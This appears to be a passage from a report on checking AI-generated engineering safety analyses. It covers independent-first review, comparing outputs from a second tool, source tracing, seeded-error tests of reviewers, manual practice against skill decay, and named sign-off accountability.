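### Independent-first review

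In independent-first review, the engineer finishes their own analysis before reading the tool's draft, so the draft cannot narrow their search. Any difference between the two analyses also gives the team something specific to investigate. For example, if the engineer has listed the shared supply and the tool has not, someone has to explain why.

The evidence for this order is indirect but encouraging. Kunar's experiment on finding rare cancers supports it, as does Siddique's formula, although the formula's inputs are assumptions. Siddique also cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on AI advice when the design made them think for themselves first.

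An independent analysis takes nearly as much work as writing the safety analysis by hand. If a plant has 40 unwanted events and an engineer needs five hours to work out the causes of each, analysing all 40 independently takes 200 hours, while analysing only the four worst takes 20. Stein therefore reserves the method for findings where an undetected error would be serious enough to justify the work.

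If the team uses the tool's output to decide which findings are important, it may skip a severe hazard that the tool rated as minor or never listed. In the automotive tests by Wu and colleagues, models often rated hazards too low. It is safer to choose the important events before anyone runs the tool, starting from the accidents the plant must avoid.

### A second tool built differently

A project can also run a second tool and compare the results, which works best if the tools are likely to make different mistakes. For the two-pump system, a fault tree generator would show that a power cut stops both pumps. If a language model's FMEA lists only one pump as stopping, comparing the two results reveals the error. Conversely, a language model might identify a power cut that the fault tree generator misses because its model doesn't include the power supply.

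Two language models are a weaker combination. Tan cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that the models' errors were substantially correlated. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Tan also cites a study by Goel and colleagues, which found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Tan therefore advises against treating agreement between models as proof of correctness unless someone has measured how often the models are right when they agree.

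Running a second tool takes little effort, but comparing the outputs can take a lot of work. Tetteh and colleagues match the entries in two analyses by their wording, which undercounted agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points compared with a program that matches by meaning. An engineer would have to work through many apparent disagreements that are only differences in phrasing, and could easily stop paying attention before reaching a real one. The program that matches by meaning may miss real disagreements by pairing entries that differ in an important detail.

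### Tracing claims to their sources

When a generated analysis links each statement to a source, a reviewer can check the statement without searching hundreds of pages. The links also make it easier to correct many errors at once. If 30 rows of an FMEA rest on the same outdated wiring diagram, a reviewer who discovers this in one row can find the other 29 immediately.

Tracing is more reliable for catching invented numbers, such as the leak limit in the Idaho trial, than for catching real numbers that the draft misdescribes. It cannot reveal a missing row, because there is nothing to trace. Checking every statement can also take up much of the time that the draft saved.

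Stein also wants tools to display the assumptions behind each finding and how sensitive the result is to them. For example, a tool might show that the plant meets its target only if the supply fails less than once in 5,000 demands. A reviewer would then know which number to check first. There is little evidence that such displays reduce over-reliance, and explanations did little to help the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial.

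Tetteh and colleagues' hazard analysis tool records where its output came from. For every request to a language model, it logs the time, the model, the settings and a *hash* of the request and the reply. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes whenever the text does. The tool also saves a record of each run that identifies the system description, the instructions and the software version. If someone later alters the description, its hash no longer matches the record.

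By default, the log contains only the hashes. This protects confidential designs, but an investigator cannot recover the original text from the log. A company that expects to investigate mistakes would have to keep the full text somewhere secure.

The tool also runs eight automatic checks on the finished analysis for problems such as vague wording, unverified standards and incomplete links. It will not produce a PDF or email the report until the analysis passes. Engineers can always read the failed version to correct it. They can also override the block by giving a reason, which the tool records word for word.

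This helps prevent people from sending out an unfinished report by accident. It helps much less with missing hazards, because the checks cover the text and not the plant. The software also accepts any non-blank text as a reason for an override. An organisation that wants overrides to be justified needs a person to read the reasons, and should be concerned if most of them cite deadlines.

### Seeded errors

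A *seeded error* is a known mistake that someone plants in a document to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. Software testers have long planted faults in programs for a similar purpose. Seeding errors gives an organisation a detection rate for its own reviewers and tool, which the clinical trials and student experiments cannot provide. The Idaho trial did not measure such a rate.

Suppose a safety manager plants 20 errors in a generated FMEA with 500 rows, and the reviewer finds 14. The estimated detection rate is 14/20, or 70 per cent. With only 20 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. The test rules out a reviewer who catches nearly everything or nearly nothing, but it doesn't give a precise detection rate.

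The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If the reviewer found seven real errors along with the 14 planted ones, and real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the table originally had about 7/0.7 = 10 real errors, so about three are left. The ends of the interval give a range of one to eight. The true uncertainty is greater, because chance also affects how many real errors the reviewer found.

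Even a reviewer who finds all 20 planted errors could have a miss rate as high as 14 per cent (at one-sided 95 per cent confidence). Tan gives about 3/*n* as the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* independent trials without a failure. To show that reviewers miss fewer than 1 per cent of errors, the manager would have to plant about 300, and the reviewers would have to find them all.

The overall rate can also hide differences between kinds of error. Suppose the manager had changed ten rows and deleted ten others, and the reviewer found all ten changed rows but only four of the deleted ones. The overall rate is still 70 per cent, but the rate for deleted rows is 40 per cent, with an interval from 12 to 74. A manager who looked only at the overall rate would be too confident that the reviewer would notice deleted rows.

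The test provides almost no information about kinds of error that nobody planted. If neither the tool nor the manager has realised that both pumps share a supply, the table has no row about it for the manager to delete, so the score cannot show whether the reviewer would have thought of it. As Gan and Gan put it, seeded cases measure detection of the seeded classes. An organisation can widen the test by asking maintenance or operations staff to suggest errors, or by using causes of real accidents that the tool missed, but it cannot cover every kind of unknown error.

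Gan and Gan also recommend counting false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected every row would find every wrong one. The test should be blind, because people who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual. The manager has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all afterwards, because any left in the approved analysis would be a hazard.

Repeated tests are especially valuable because other signs of careful review are ambiguous. Stein suggests tracking the share of the AI's findings that reviewers change. If it falls from 10 to 2 per cent over a year, the tool may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking carefully. Improvement is the better explanation if they still find about 70 per cent of planted errors, but if they find only 30 per cent, they are missing too many.

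### Regular review without AI

Regularly doing some analyses without AI keeps engineers in practice and shows the organisation how well they perform unaided. Other professions already require regular practice. Gan and Gan report that a US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days.

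An organisation also has to record whether the practice happens. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

Gan and Gan (September 2026) use a mathematical model to explain why organisations may let skills decline even when they see the danger. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose training helps people find an extra half of the errors that an automated checker misses. If a weak checker misses 30 errors, people find 15 more with the training. If a strong checker misses only two, they find one more. The training costs the same in both cases, so an organisation with a strong checker has less reason to pay for it. But if that checker stops working, people have to find all the errors themselves.

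In the model, an organisation chooses how much practice and training to fund so as to minimise the combined cost of training and undetected errors. Gan and Gan calculate what happens with three checkers of different quality:

| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while the checker works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
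| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model, not from measurements of real reviewers, and they depend on the values Gan and Gan chose for the cost of training, the speed at which skills fade and the frequency of failures. They do show that a large drop can occur without carelessness, since it happens in the model even though the organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every error.

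The figures still support using a better checker. Averaged over periods when the checker works and periods when it doesn't, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the organisation with the worst. The first organisation is weak mainly in the early part of each checker failure. This matters most when errors must be caught immediately, for example when a plant has to restart after an emergency repair.

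The organisation could instead set a minimum for unaided skill, such as detecting at least half of all errors at any time without the checker. In the model, this raises costs by about 15 per cent with the best checker and does not raise them with the other two. The organisation could also treat more doubtful cases as errors when the checker fails. Accepting false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent would immediately raise detection from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. If the decision can wait until the checker is working again, the organisation may not need much unaided skill.

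Training people after the checker fails takes time to help. Suppose skill fades by 10 per cent per period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To have enough skill for each of the first four decisions, the organisation must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.37 times the required level.

All this assumes that people know the checker has failed. They will easily notice if a language model is offline, but one that performs badly on an unfamiliar type of reactor may produce tables that look as good as ever. Reviewers would then face unfamiliar work without knowing that they had to rely on their own judgement. Gan and Gan suggest also testing the checker regularly on new cases to reveal any unnoticed loss of accuracy.

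The time that manual practice adds depends on how much time the tool saves. Suppose an FMEA takes ten hours by hand and one hour with the tool, roughly the difference that Wei and colleagues measured. Ten FMEAs then take ten hours with the tool. If engineers write one of the ten by hand, the total rises to 19 hours. That is nearly double, but still less than a fifth of the 100 hours the team would need without the tool.

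### Named accountability

Stein would make the person who approves a generated finding clearly responsible for its correctness, so that nobody can shift the responsibility to the team, the procedure or the tool's good record. People should check more carefully when they know they will have to defend the result. The experiments Stein cites found this benefit only when people felt personally accountable, so a signature probably helps only if the engineer regards it as a personal judgement.

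The wording of the sign-off can encourage reviewers to do their own analysis first. A reviewer can easily sign "I have reviewed this FMEA" after a quick read, but would find it harder to sign "I worked out the causes of these four events before opening the draft, and found these two differences". Stein also wants reviewers to write down their doubts and the alternatives they considered, and organisations to protect people whose conclusions differ from the AI's. Without that protection, reviewers whose objections delay a project may learn to stop objecting.

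Giving reviewers responsibility for a decision does not replace the training and time they need to check it. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Patriot air defence system shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. An analysis that Stein cites attributes this to unwarranted trust in the classifications, which resulted from the way the system was developed, the organisation's culture and training that put too little emphasis on independent checks. The crews already had formal authority over the decision to fire, and a clearer statement of their responsibility would not have taught them how to check a classification.

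Naming a responsible engineer can add more work than it seems to, because an engineer who expects to be blamed for any mistake may redo the whole analysis by hand or reject correct rows to be safe. The organisation can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand which checks the engineer will do and allowing enough hours for them.
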